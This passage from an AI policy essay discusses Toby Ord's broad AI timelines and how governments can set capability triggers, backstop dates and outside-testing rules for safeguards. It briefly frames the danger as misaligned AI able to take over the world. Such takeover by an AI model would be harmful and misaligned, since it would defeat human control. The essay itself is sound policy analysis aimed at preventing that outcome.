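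Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues against relying on any one date. Well-informed people from different fields disagree about AI timelines, so a person who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that nearly everyone who disagrees is mistaken. The experts on either side also have wide ranges. Ord's forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives a 50% chance that it arrives by 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

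Ord gives policymakers two warnings. First, wide uncertainty does not entitle them to pick the most convenient date within the range, just as a mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not plan as if it won't. Second, they cannot wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until the event is close, when only blunt responses will be left.

A wide range usually raises F(L) for lead times shorter than the median, so it is not usually a reason to wait. Ord gives a probability of about 20% for the next five years. Interpolating linearly from there to his 50% year gives about 41% for ten years, twice the threshold in the example above. His milestone isn't HLMI, so the figures are not directly comparable, but someone with his views would buy the stopgap.

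Ord applies the same reasoning to slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so on his forecast it has a 20% chance of coming too late, which lowers its expected value by 20%. A book that was several times better than the next-best option would still be several times better after that reduction. Ord thinks most of the world prepares too little for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more.

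One reply to the essay argued that most people should still focus on short timelines, because early arrival would be more dangerous and work aimed at it would mostly remain useful if AI came later. The commenter also gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. If a book would come too late once that happened, this would halve the book's value. The claim about work remaining useful seems right for testing capacity and trained staff, but less so for emergency restrictions, which are a burden in every year that nothing happens.

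Ord mainly discusses how a community should divide its efforts. A legislature cannot put a fifth of a law into force the way a community can assign a fifth of its people to one scenario. It can still hedge by splitting the policy into parts, starting the cheap, slow ones now and holding the expensive, fast ones until a trigger is met.

Ord's milestone also shows why planning and triggering need different definitions. Another commenter objected that people would argue for years about whether AI had become able to take over. Ord replied that if he used a precise, checkable milestone, he would have to forecast how it relates to the things that matter. For planning, he is probably right to prefer the vague milestone. A trigger has to use the checkable one, so the factor between the trigger and the danger level has to account for how that milestone relates to the danger, which is the forecast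 Ord wanted to avoid.

### Asking for the forecasts and writing the rule

An official commissioning forecasts should ask for the probability that the milestone arrives within the lead time. The official should also ask the same forecasters how many years it will take for the milestone's probability to reach the threshold, C/B. With a ten-year lead time and a 20% threshold, the two questions are "How likely is HLMI within ten years?" and "In how many years will HLMI be 20% likely?"

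The official can then check each forecaster's answers against each other. Someone who says "10%" and "eight years" has contradicted herself, because a probability that reaches 20% after eight years cannot be 10% after ten. The official can show her the conflict and ask which answer she wants to change. No one has tested whether revised answers are more accurate, and she may simply change whichever is easier. Even so, the official learns from a contradiction at the threshold that her forecast can't settle the decision. In the AI researcher surveys, the conflict is between two halves of the sample, so no individual can be asked to resolve it.

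The official should publish both sets of answers and the range of thresholds over which they lead to different decisions. For example, the official could write, "Researchers gave 10% or 23% depending on the question, so the question format affects the decision only if protection costs between 10% and 23% of the loss it avoids." Readers with a different view of the costs can then work out whether the disagreement matters for them, which they couldn't do from an average alone.

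A capability trigger should come with the danger level, the time the safeguards take, the assumed doubling time and the allowance for measurement error, so that anyone can recalculate the trigger when the measured doubling time changes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers be able to revise thresholds and replace the metrics they use. That power is safer with an outside body than with the companies bound by the threshold, since a company could use it to delay its own obligations.

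Because the test may fail, the rule also needs a latest date, on which the safeguards start even if nobody has reported the capability. The EU's proposed condition for its high-risk rules had such a date in case the standards came late. Here the date guards against a missed warning, and the lead-time rule can help to set it. If q is the probability that the tests miss the arrival of HLMI, the safeguards should be in place by the year T in which

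q × F(T) = C/B.

Suppose the safeguards cost 2% of the loss they would avoid, and the tests have a 20% chance of missing HLMI. F(T) is then 10%. In the 2023 survey, the half given fixed probabilities reached 10% after five years, and the half given fixed years reached it after ten. The two formats still disagree, but a government that picks the wrong date now has a trigger that works four times out of five. Without any trigger, the safeguards would have to be in place within about one or two years. If the tests have a 50% chance of missing HLMI, F(T) falls to 4%, and the dates move up to about two and four years. A reliable test therefore lets a government wait several more years before starting costly safeguards.

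The rule should also cover gaps in testing. If nobody outside the company has tested its newest models for six months, capability may have more than tripled at the November pace, so the regulator can conclude very little from a trigger that has not been met. The simplest remedy is to treat the trigger as met until a new test shows otherwise, which also gives developers a reason to allow outside testing.
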